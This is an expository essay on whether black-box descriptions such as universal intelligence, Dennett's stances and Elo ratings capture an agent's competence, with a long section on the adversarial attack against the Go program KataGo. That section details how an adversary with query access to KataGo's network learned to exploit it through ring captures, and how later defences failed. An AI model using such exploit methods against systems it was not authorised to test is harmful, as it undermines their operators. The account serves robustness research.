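# Whether an agent's competence can be understood without modelling its internal structure

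## What it means to describe an agent from outside

An agent is anything that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a stock trader, a foraging ant or a thermostat. A black-box description of an agent covers only what the agent does in different circumstances and how well it succeeds. It leaves out the agent's internal structure, meaning the parts and processes inside it that produce its behaviour. The question of whether such a description can amount to an understanding of the agent's skill comes up in psychology, economics, biology and computer science.

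*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a paper on how to define machine intelligence, illustrates the difficulty with a simple guessing game. A player watches someone toss two 50-cent coins and must guess, before they settle, how many heads will show. The player wins both coins for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to always guess "one", which wins an average of 50 cents per round.

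Suppose there are two players. The first can only guess "one". The second also guesses "one", but it counts the heads and will change its guess if the coins turn out to be strongly biased. As long as the coins are fair, both make the same guesses and win the same money. An observer with a full record of the play could predict either player but could not tell which was which. Does that observer understand why they win?

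### The agent and its environment

The standard setup for such questions splits the world into an agent and an environment. The environment produces an observation, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In Legg and Hutter's version, each observation comes with a reward, a number that marks how good the agent's situation is, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. The agent's policy is a function, π, that maps its history of observations to its next action, or to probabilities of actions if it behaves partly at random. Legg and Hutter leave open what computes the function, which could be an algorithm or a person pushing buttons on a keyboard.

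*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a research post on the forum LessWrong, adds a hidden state to both the environment and the policy. Each action changes the environment's state, which the policy sees only through its next observation. That observation changes the policy's own state, its memory, and the next action depends on that memory. In the coin game, the environment's hidden state includes the bias of the coins, which neither player can see. The policy's hidden state is the running count of heads, which one player keeps and the other doesn't, and which the observer cannot see. The post uses the neutral word "policy" to leave open whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure.

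The textbook chapter *Agents Situated in Environments* describes agents in much the same way and calls this a "black-box view." But the inputs it lists include the agent's prior knowledge and goals, which someone who only watches the agent would have to guess.

### Competence

Competence is the ability to bring about chosen outcomes in a stated range of environments. The definition descends from Legg and Hutter, who took the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" to be the essence of intelligence. They also turned the phrase into a formula. Let V(π, μ) be the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1. Let K(μ) be the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The universal intelligence of the policy is then

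Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment that keeps to that scale. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Nothing about the inside of the agent enters the formula, and Legg and Hutter intended this, since in their view what matters in practice is how well something works. No one can compute K exactly, so the formula is a definition and not a usable test.

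An agent's score depends heavily on how the environments are weighted. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it can only play chess, a complex environment with a small weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked after which observations scores higher, because it gains a little in a great many simple environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes tying intelligence to performance across many environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor (the preference for simpler hypotheses) to justify their weights. Other weights would give a different ranking. This seems a good reason to describe an agent's competence only together with the range of environments it covers, since a single number hides that Deep Blue is superb at chess and helpless elsewhere.

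Another objection concerns the word "intelligence". *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, also a forum post, points out that most agents could achieve far fewer goals if they lost their legs, even though they could think as well as before. They would be less competent, but it sounds wrong to call them less intelligent. The post applies the same reasoning to companies, which some people treat as existing examples of superintelligence. A company can do more than a single person can in many domains, but it also has a very different interface with the world, and one has to account for that before attributing the difference to intelligence. On this view, competence depends on many things, including sensors, limbs, processing speed and memory. One entry in Legg and Hutter's own survey, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), already leaves out the body by counting only "the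 computational part" of the ability to achieve goals.

Legg and Hutter's phrase is open to the objection, but their formula arguably is not. In the formula, the agent is only the function π, which outputs symbols such as "left" and "right". If those symbols no longer move a pair of legs, the environment has changed but π has not, so its score across all environments stays the same. The standard setup requires a boundary between the agent and its environment, and whether legs belong to the agent depends on where one draws it.

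### What the description leaves out

A black-box description omits the agent's constitution, its adaptation and its embedding.

An agent's constitution is what it consists of, including its internal structure. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can glance at the outside and predict when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring, a battery or sunlight, or whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. Ignoring these details doesn't make the prediction less reliable unless something happens to the clock that bears on its materials, such as someone pumping it full of liquid helium.

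Adaptation is a change that an agent undergoes, by learning or self-adjustment, in response to what happens to it. Some definitions of intelligence centre on it. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses Legg and Hutter's definition alongside one by Wang, who defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Yet adaptation is hard to see from outside. Suppose each coin in the guessing game starts to land heads nine times in ten, so that two heads come up 81 per cent of the time and one head only 18 per cent. The player who can only guess "one" now wins an average of 18 cents a round, while the player who keeps count will sooner or later switch to "two" and average 81 cents. A milder change might not reveal this difference. If each coin landed heads 60 per cent of the time, "one" would still be the best guess and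 the two players would still look alike.

*Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* offers a more general account, which sorts the ways an agent gets from observation to action into levels. Level 1 is like a lookup table that pairs observations with actions. At level 2, an algorithm or model works out the action, perhaps using memories and current preferences; the post cites the good regulator theorem for the view that the most useful models will often be partial simulations of the environment. Level 3 is any algorithm that alters level 2, or level 3 itself, according to some measure of improvement. Given a particular body, an agent's competence comes largely from level 2. If everything is already well adjusted and nothing unusual happens, level 3 doesn't affect performance, so an observer can infer it only from what the agent does in new circumstances.

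Even then the inference can fail. A commenter on the post imagined a hunter-gatherer who cannot climb a thorny tree and works out how to knock the fruit down with a long branch. The author replied that someone with a flexible enough model of the scene could do this using level 2 alone. The problem is new to the hunter, but the hunter can solve it without changing their model of the world.

A policy in Legg and Hutter's sense is one fixed function from whole histories to actions. That function already includes the counting player's switch to "two" as its response to histories full of heads. In these terms, the player stays the same as its history gets longer. Saying that the player learned adds a claim about what happened inside it.

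An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it acts on, with no clean boundary between the two. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to affect. She is smaller than that world, so no complete model of it fits in her head. She is made of the same material as everything else in it, so she can modify herself and things can go wrong within her.

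Even choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill becomes puzzling for an agent in Emmy's position if she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the five. A common way to value the ten is to calculate what she should expect, conditional on taking it. But she gives taking it a probability of zero, so the calculation requires dividing by zero.

The standard setup describes what Demski and Garrabrant call "dualistic" agents, like Alexei. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* uses this setup deliberately, partly because frameworks for embedded agents are much harder to work with. In this simplification, the environment can act on the policy only through observations, so the setup has no natural way to represent a blow to the head, which changes the policy itself.

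### Dennett's three stances

People routinely predict what an agent will do without looking inside it. In an influential account of how they do this, *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) used a chess-playing computer to distinguish three strategies, which he called stances. Someone taking the physical stance predicts the machine's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. This works for everything in principle, but it is hopeless in practice for predicting a chess move. Only the physical stance, however, can predict a breakdown, such as the failure of a flooded computer. Someone taking the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the machine will carry out its program. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the machine as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects the move that best serves those goals.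 The choice of stance is practical, so an opponent will take the intentional stance, someone redesigning the machine the design stance, and a repairman the physical stance.

The intentional stance is a black-box method, since it ascribes beliefs and desires without any claim about what inside the machine corresponds to them. *True Believers* argues that the stance is still more than a useful fiction for people who cannot do the physics, because it alone picks out patterns that exist whether or not anyone looks for them. Dennett supports this with a thought experiment that develops an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians who can calculate the motion of every particle on Earth predict human behaviour without thinking of anyone as believing or wanting anything. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and foresee each movement of his fingers and vocal cords.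 Dennett argues that they still miss something if they do not see that countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market.

An observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. This keeps the idea from applying to everything. For example, one can describe a lectern as wanting to stay where it is, but the description predicts nothing that people did not already know.

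Dennett does not claim that a pattern in behaviour guarantees a matching pattern in the brain. He expects some version of that claim to prove correct, but treats it as a separate empirical question. He also distinguishes having a good strategy from knowing why it works. For people, his short answer is that evolution has designed them to believe and want roughly what they ought to, but he calls this answer uninformative and does not know how the machinery does it.

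The gap between describing an agent from outside and knowing how it works inside matters most when circumstances change. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarises Dennett's view for readers concerned with AI safety. In a comment, Rohin Shah objected that even if an AI system has been predictable from the intentional stance in every situation so far, that alone is no reason to expect it to be predictable in a situation unlike any of them. jbkjr largely agreed, replying that the stance could still define what an agent is, but that trusting its predictions under new conditions would require further assumptions about how the system works inside.

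### Simon's ant

Some of an agent's apparent skill may come from its environment. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, describes an ant walking home across a beach. It angles up a steep slope and detours around a pebble, leaving a track of irregular segments that follow a general direction. Drawn on paper, the track could be that of a skier on a rocky slope or a sloop beating upwind. Its geometry is complex and hard to describe, but Simon attributes that complexity to the surface of the beach. The ant has a rough sense of where home lies and deals with each obstacle as it comes, and another small creature with the same home might well follow a very similar path.

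Simon calls this an empirical hypothesis. To test it, a researcher would assume that the ant follows a few simple rules, such as climbing steep slopes obliquely and going around obstacles it cannot cross, and check whether they account for its behaviour on this beach and similar ones. The hypothesis allows for ants being complex at the level of cells, as they plainly are. Simon proposes the same of human thinking, with the large qualification that he counts most of a person's memory as part of the environment.

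Simon also remarks that the ant is easily trapped into deep detours. Its rules work because the beach contains few such traps, and the ant need not know that. Tacit structure means regularities like this one, which an agent's success depends on but which the agent need not represent. In a cleaner example from *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a policy of keeping to the left wall always gets through a maze without loops. The policy succeeds mostly because the maze has no loops, but it contains no information about their absence.

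The behaviour of real ants partly supports Simon. *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* reports that *Cataglyphis* desert ants on the featureless salt pans of North Africa return by a direct route from foraging trips of up to 1,200 metres. Their path home doesn't wind like that of Simon's ant on the beach, because there is nothing to steer around. But the "general sense" of home that Simon takes for granted requires a good deal of machinery. The ant keeps a running estimate of where the nest lies by combining the distances it has walked with the directions, which it gets mainly from the sky.

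Experimenters used intervention to find out how desert ants measure distance, because watching them come home does not settle the question. Intervention is deliberately changing the agent or its environment to see what success depends on. Ants carrying food judge distance as well as unladen ones, which according to *Walking on inclines* rules out energy use as the measure. An experiment by Wittlinger and co-workers showed that the ants have a kind of step counter. They have a second gauge that uses the flow of the ground across the visual field, and *Two distance memories in desert ants* reports disabling it by covering the lower part of the ants' eyes.

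An agent's skill can make its internal structure harder to infer from its behaviour. Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, compares the perfectly rational person of economic theory to a supremely skilful actor, whose behaviour reveals what the environment demands and nothing about his own cognitive make-up. In Simon's view, that make-up shows where adaptation falls short. If he is right, a record of unbroken success is poor evidence about internal structure, and an agent's mistakes are worth more attention than its score.

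### Prediction and explanation

An outside observer might hope to predict an agent's behaviour, or to explain its success. Explaining its success requires explanatory knowledge, which means knowing why the agent succeeds well enough to say how its success would change if someone altered the agent or its environment.

An observer can predict an agent's behaviour without being able to explain it, or the reverse. The opponent of a chess computer may anticipate many of its moves by asking what the best move would be, and still have no idea how the computer finds them or what kind of position would defeat it. Simon's ant is closer to the reverse case. Nobody could predict its track without a survey of the beach, but a sense of direction, a few rules and some facts about the terrain explain much of how it gets home.

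In the coin game, an outside description fully explains the winnings of the player who can only guess "one". The coins are fair, and "one" is the best guess for fair coins. The same explanation covers the winnings of the player who keeps count, as long as the coins stay fair. But it doesn't show that this player would recover if someone swapped the coins for biased ones.

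## A Go program with a superhuman rating

The ratings of chess and Go players are black-box descriptions that people use every day. A rating is a single number that depends only on whom a player has faced and what the results were. The best-known system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, turns the difference between two ratings into a forecast. If a player leads an opponent by d points, the player's expected score is

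1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each expect 0.5. With a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, so the expected score is 1/1.32, or 76 per cent. With a lead of 400 points it is 1/1.1, or 91 per cent. After each game, the system raises the rating of a player who did better than the forecast and lowers the rating of one who did worse.

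If there are no draws, a lead of 200 points means odds of about 3.2 to 1, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose Ann leads Ben by 200 points and Ben leads Cara by 200. The system then forecasts that Ann will beat Cara ten times for every loss, even if the two have never met. That leads add up in this way is a substantial assumption about players, and most of the usefulness of ratings comes from it.

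Ratings can also be calculated without looking inside a player, so the same scale can cover people and programs of any construction. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, list three versions of the Go program KataGo that ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th on an online Go server, among strong European players. Forecasts based on ratings are easy to test because programs can play each other automatically, although detecting small differences takes many games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, a study of programs for a digital card game, puts the uncertainty in a win rate after 1,000 games at about 3 percentage points, which is about 20 Elo points for evenly matched players.

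### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

A rating can be used to predict who will win, but not which moves the winner will play. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than "Mr. G", a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart, and could only guess the same next move for both, whichever looked best. The belief is still testable because it predicts that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov.

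Yudkowsky compares this to a ride to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict any of the turns but can confidently predict the arrival. This prediction requires knowing that the driver wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city.

A LessWrong commenter on *Belief in intelligence* found nothing strange in this. Anyone who sets a thermostat can predict the room's temperature without predicting when the heating will come on. The commenter argued that Kasparov's record of beating ordinary masters is likewise enough to predict that he will beat another one. This seems right, and a rating uses only that kind of record. But a track record supports a forecast only to the extent that the next opponent resembles the earlier ones, whereas knowing how Kasparov wins might support forecasts about new kinds of opponents.

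A match in July 2026 illustrates Yudkowsky's point. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favour, worth about 18 points. He had chosen the handicap because he believed humans cannot beat AI in an even game. KataGo's second move in the first game surprised him so much that he said it made a month of preparation useless (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He lost that game but won the series 2–1, and said afterwards that he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026).

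In the forum post *Vingean agency*, Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, names this kind of knowledge after Vernor Vinge, a writer who discussed how hard it is to predict anyone smarter than oneself. In his example, Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He can't predict her actions, but he expects them to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. He has little need to track her beliefs separately from his own. If Alice wants cheese and turns left, Bob concludes that there is probably cheese to the left.

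Demski points out that this sort of agency disappears when the observer understands enough. If Bob comes to understand more than Alice, he can predict what she does step by step and no longer needs to treat her as a force that somehow reaches its goals. Most cases lie in between, where each knows things the other doesn't. Demski understands how ants find the food in the house, for instance, but usually just thinks of them as finding it, because that takes less effort.

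Someone playing Go against KataGo appears to be in Bob's position. They expect the program's moves to be at least as good as their own, and this expectation holds in nearly every game, but Wang and colleagues found a way to make it fail.

### An opponent for KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last of them, the whole group comes off the board.

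KataGo learned Go mostly by playing against itself. Given a position, its neural network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimated chance of winning. The program can play straight from these outputs or use them to guide a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimated that without search, the strongest network of the time played like a weak professional, and that with more than about 128 visits, it played better than any human. At 512 visits, they put its rating at about 4,500, more than 600 points above the top human's.

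Wang and colleagues made that estimate indirectly, without using matches between KataGo and the best humans. They started with ELF OpenGo, an older program that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and linked it to KataGo through the results of games between programs. They added or subtracted rating points at each step, so the conclusion depends on the same assumption used to forecast Ann's results against Cara.

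To find a weakness, the researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random settings and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it chose the moves that looked best for itself, as usual, but took KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose. The researchers then gave KataGo more and more search, up to 131,072 visits a move.

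Their first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, through an odd trick. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn, and the adversary produced positions in which KataGo passed too early, while it was behind under the scoring rules in force. The researchers blocked this by adding a rule to KataGo that forbade such passes, after which the adversary lost all of its games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program. It used about 14 per cent of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo, and it also beat the original, unpatched version:

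| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games | Rating lead this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 | No finite number |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 | 623 points |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 | 263 points |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 | 164 points |

More search helps KataGo, but it is too slow to be a practical defence. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. In five positions from games KataGo had lost, the researchers allowed it a billion visits, and it still chose a losing move every time.

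The adversary wins in much the same way each time. Early on, it places a small group that looks dead in one part of the board. KataGo surrounds the group, and its own stones gradually join up into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. In one game the researchers describe, until move 189 KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found. KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and collapses shortly before the capture, often just one move before. The adversary doesn't form these rings or win on boards smaller than 12 by 12.

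The adversary plays badly against people. A member of the team who was a novice at Go beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The researchers also let the public play it online for a month, and after more than 2,300 games its rank was about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The adversary was at some disadvantage in these tests because it still predicted its opponents' moves with KataGo's network, but the researchers doubt that a better model of human play would have helped it much.

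The strategy is simple enough for a person to copy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the top KataGo-based program on the same server. Pelrine also won after giving that program nine free stones, a handicap that would let a human professional beat almost anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against several other leading Go programs.

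### Why one number cannot hold these results

The adversary's 97 per cent win rate against KataGo implies a lead of about 600 points. If KataGo's rating at 4,096 visits is at least 4,500, the adversary's must be at least 5,100. By the formula, the top human of the time, rated 3,845, would then beat the adversary in about one game in 1,400, and a novice would almost never win. But the adversary actually loses to amateurs, which implies that its rating is lower than theirs, and theirs are far below KataGo's. No set of ratings can fit all these results, because the adversary would have to be rated above KataGo, KataGo above the amateurs, and the amateurs above the adversary.

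A rating system would still assign the adversary a rating. That rating would depend on how many of its games were against KataGo and how many were against people, and it would mispredict the results of both. KataGo's own rating would drop if enough copies of the adversary joined the pool of players.

Two programs with similar ratings can also have different weaknesses. When neither used search, KataGo with the rule against early passing won 456 of 1,000 games against KataGo without it, which puts it about 31 rating points behind. Yet the first adversary almost always beat the version without the rule, which was slightly stronger, and never beat the version with it. Like the two players in the coin game, the two versions differ noticeably only in certain circumstances. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in its card game, where closely matched programs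 finished 28 points apart against an opponent trained specifically to beat them, though with only one training run for each defence.

KataGo's rating therefore depended on the kind of opponents it had faced. They were trying to be good at Go in general, and such players rarely create large rings of stones. KataGo's success relied on that rarity, a tacit feature of its environment like the shortage of deep traps on the beach that Simon's ant crosses. A model trained on New York taxi routes fails in a comparable way when detours push it off its usual paths. The rating is still a sound summary of ordinary play, as Shin's match confirms. But it measures average performance against a certain population of opponents, so we can't use it to put a limit on how badly KataGo might do against the opponent best able to exploit its weaknesses.

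There was some reason to hope that the limit would go away on its own. A program that trains against itself always faces an opponent that profits from its mistakes, and idealised versions of this process provably arrive at a strategy that nobody can exploit. Researchers had also argued that rock-paper-scissors loops become rarer in real games as skill rises. The results for KataGo are strong evidence against relying on either argument for an actual program.

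### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding positions with rings to its training, using them to start about 0.08 per cent of its practice games. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer win against KataGo with a moderate amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the new network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. The extra training lowered the adversary's win rate against the older network from 97 to 56 per cent.

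Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. One was Wu's own, which had by then been running for much longer. A new adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, and in 27 per cent at 65,536 visits according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI. Wu added positions from that attack too, but another adversary, using a larger, more elongated ring, beat the May 2024 network in 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The team also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

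As another defence, the team spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. This made attacks take more computing power but did not prevent them. The final KataGo beat the adversaries from earlier rounds almost every time, but the last adversary, with about a quarter of the computing power, won 42 per cent of games against it at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81 per cent at 512 visits, though only 4 per cent at 4,096.

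The remaining defence was to change the type of network. All the Go programs known to have the weakness probably used convolutional networks, which build up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and this seemed a plausible cause. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players, but an adversary using rings still beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

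KataGo has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports much stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Given the 2024 experiment, neither the added strength nor the new architecture is a good reason to assume that the weakness is gone. Ke Jie, a former world champion who once lost to AlphaGo, said on a live stream in August 2026 that people can now beat the top programs by pretending to be hopeless at Go, even after giving the programs nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes his explanation that the program doesn't know what its opponent is doing. His remark isn't a measurement, but it fits Pelrine's results.

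### What is known of the cause

Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed only in a stone or two, moved or recoloured to complete or break the ring. The change made almost no difference to the state of the game, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This intervention on the input shows, without examining the program's internal structure, that the ring itself affects the evaluation.

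The researchers also looked inside the network and found that in layer 26 of about 40, a few channels, each holding one value per point on the board, responded very differently to the complete and the broken ring. The same channels stood out when they compared the older network with one that had trained on Wu's positions. The channels showed nothing unusual when the ring already had a gap and the researchers moved an irrelevant stone. But the two networks began to differ several layers earlier, so these channels may reflect the error without being its source.

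Wu has suggested that information about liberties may travel around the ring from stone to stone, and that the network may be unable to detect when it has returned to a point it has already counted. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. This would explain KataGo's confidence, but nobody has confirmed it. Because convolutional networks are not the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect the training process. A program trained only against copies of itself may learn a way of evaluating groups that works in the positions both sides tend to produce, and never encounter the positions where it fails.

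### Whether games alone revealed the flaw

A defender of black-box description can reply that the adversary found the flaw by playing games. On this view, KataGo's rating was based on too narrow a set of opponents, and the remedy is to test it against a wider range.

How far the reply succeeds depends on what the attackers had access to. They couldn't see the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or use them to calculate which moves would do the most harm. But they could give the network any position and read its move probabilities, and the adversary did this throughout its search on every move. When KataGo plays without search, those probabilities are its policy, so reading them is a form of outside observation, though it reveals far more than watching games. When KataGo searches, they are an intermediate product inside the program that an ordinary opponent never sees.

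This access seems to have helped the adversary. Against KataGo with a million visits, it lost 9 of 50 games, and in 5 of those it had been winning at some point. In all five, it would have found the right move if it had simulated KataGo's search as well as its network. Against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, the adversary still predicted replies with KataGo's network, and it won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of games. Those programs may also be harder to exploit in this way, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of access.

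The reply is right that finding the attack did not, in principle, require looking inside the program. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead use a separate network trained to imitate the victim's moves, though they expect this training to take a very large number of games. Pelrine needed no access to the opposing network, but he learned from an adversary that had it. Ordinary play had been a poor way to discover the attack. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness. Wu had noticed that such programs misjudge rings, but nobody knew that an opponent could produce the rings reliably.

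A full description of how KataGo would play in every possible game would include all of its losses to the adversary. A rating or any feasible set of test games covers only a tiny part of that policy, and the repairs show how little the tested part can reveal about the rest. Each repaired network did well against the attacks its developers already had, but a few months of further training produced another successful attack. To predict whether a repair would withstand new attacks, someone would need to know how the network judges whether a group is safe.

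## Market traders who choose at random

Economists routinely predict what buyers, sellers and firms will do without knowing how they decide. They usually assume that each one optimises, which means choosing whatever brings the most profit or satisfaction. In 1953 the American economist Milton Friedman argued that this method could be justified even if the assumption was false.

Friedman's best-known example, which he developed with the statistician Leonard Savage, was an expert billiard player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls, judged every angle exactly and did the calculations instantly. Friedman knew that no billiard player does this. He trusted the predictions because a player who could not somehow reach much the same result would not be an expert. He argued that firms likewise behave as if they knew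 their costs and the demand for their products and calculated the most profitable course, whatever business people may say about how they set prices.

For firms, Friedman added an argument from selection. A firm might make its decisions by habit or even by chance, but it prospers and grows if they happen to match a profit-maximiser's, and loses resources if they don't. The "as if" treatment is therefore a black-box description that uses the mathematics of optimisation.

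Friedman expected such a hypothesis to hold only under some conditions. For example, the formula for bodies falling in a vacuum works for a ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather. He considered the range of conditions in which a theory works to be part of the theory, and thought that people revise and extend that range as they gain experience.

### Consumers who spend at random

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker argued that one of the main predictions of optimising theory, that people buy less of a good when its price rises, holds even if consumers don't optimise. Textbooks derive this prediction from consumers who choose the best combination of goods they can afford. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* describes Becker's consumers as instead picking at random, with equal probability, from all the ways of spending their whole budget.

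Suppose a consumer divides $12 at random between flour and other things. At $2 a kilo, the consumer can buy up to 6 kilos and will buy 3 on average. At $3 a kilo, the maximum is 4 and the average is 2. The price rise lowers the average because the largest purchases are no longer affordable.

This holds only on average. A consumer who chooses afresh after the price rise has a one-in-three chance of buying more flour than before. In a large population such accidents cancel out, and Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational", a remark quoted by Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*

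Becker's argument supports Friedman in one respect, since the direction of the change in demand doesn't depend on how consumers decide. But it also means that a fall in demand when the price rises isn't evidence that they optimise. Random choice and optimisation differ in the quantities they predict. Unlike real shoppers, Becker's consumers spend half their budget on flour on average, whatever it costs.

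### A trading strategy in one line of code

Becker's consumers take prices as given. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) applied random choice to traders who set the prices themselves. The traders took part in a double auction, in which buyers announce bids and sellers announce asks. Only the highest bid and the lowest ask stand, and a trade takes place when the two meet. Most large stock exchanges work this way.

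In laboratory markets, the experimenter gives each buyer a private value for the good and each seller a private cost. A buyer's profit is the value minus the price, and a seller's is the price minus the cost. Economic theory predicts trading at the equilibrium price, at which buyers want to buy as much as sellers want to sell. The economist Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that small groups of people approach this price within a few rounds, even though none of them knows it. Researchers also measure allocative efficiency, the traders' combined profit as a share of the largest total possible.

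Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that the experiment grew out of a course on computerised trading that he began after the 1987 stock market crash. Six buyers and six sellers, mostly business students, traded in a market where theory predicted a price between $82 and $86. Their prices quickly settled in the low eighties. Each student then wrote a program to trade in the same market. The programs had little in common with one another or with the way the students had traded by hand, but their prices also settled in the predicted range, though they fluctuated more.

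The students wanted to compete against a program by their teachers, so Gode and Sunder wrote one with a one-line strategy. A seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. The program had no memory and did not learn or maximise anything. When twelve copies traded with each other, their prices were more erratic than the students' but still came close to the predicted range. They realised about 99 per cent of the possible gains, almost the same share as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a software error that would explain this, and found many errors but none that changed the result.

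Gode and Sunder also tested random traders that could bid above their values and ask below their costs. Tubaro reports that with these traders, prices swung wildly without approaching equilibrium, and efficiency was low. Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, regardless of the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

### A market with six traders

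In a smaller market, three buyers value a good at 10, 8 and 4, three sellers have costs of 2, 5 and 9, and each can trade one unit. The price only moves money from a buyer to a seller, so the total gain is the total value to the buyers who trade minus the total cost to the sellers who trade. The largest possible gain is (10 + 8) − (2 + 5) = 11.

In one sequence that reaches this total, buyer 10 first buys from seller 2, for a gain of 8. Buyer 8 then buys from seller 5, for a gain of 3. Buyer 4 and seller 9 are left, and they cannot trade without a loss.

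In another sequence, buyer 10 buys from seller 9, buyer 8 from seller 5 and buyer 4 from seller 2. Nobody loses by any of these trades, but the gains of 1, 3 and 2 add up to only 6, because the trades include seller 9, whose costs are too high, and buyer 4, who values the good too little.

The auction's rules make this second sequence unlikely. In a simple version, prices run from 0 to 12, and in each round everyone still in the market draws a new random price that would not cause them a loss. The traders with the highest bid and the lowest ask then make a deal if the bid is at least as high as the ask. Seller 9 never asks less than 9, so it has the lowest of the three asks in only about one round in 23, and it then needs a bid of at least 9, which only buyer 10 can make. Buyer 4 has the highest bid in one round in 15, and can then trade only if seller 2 asks very little. As a result, the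 first trade involves seller 9 or buyer 4 less than 2 per cent of the time.

Following every possible sequence to its end gives the full gain of 11 in about 95 per cent of cases and a gain of 6 in just under 1 per cent. (In the rest, one of the two unsuitable traders gets in and the gain is 7.) Changing the conditions shows what each of them contributes:

| Traders | How they meet | Average gain | Share of 11 |
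|---|---|---|---|
| Random, losses allowed | Auction | 6 | 55% |
| Random, no losses | Chance picks any pair who can trade without loss | 8.2 | 75% |
| Random, no losses | Auction | 10.8 | 98% |

When losses are allowed and trading goes on long enough, everyone trades eventually, so the gain is always 6.

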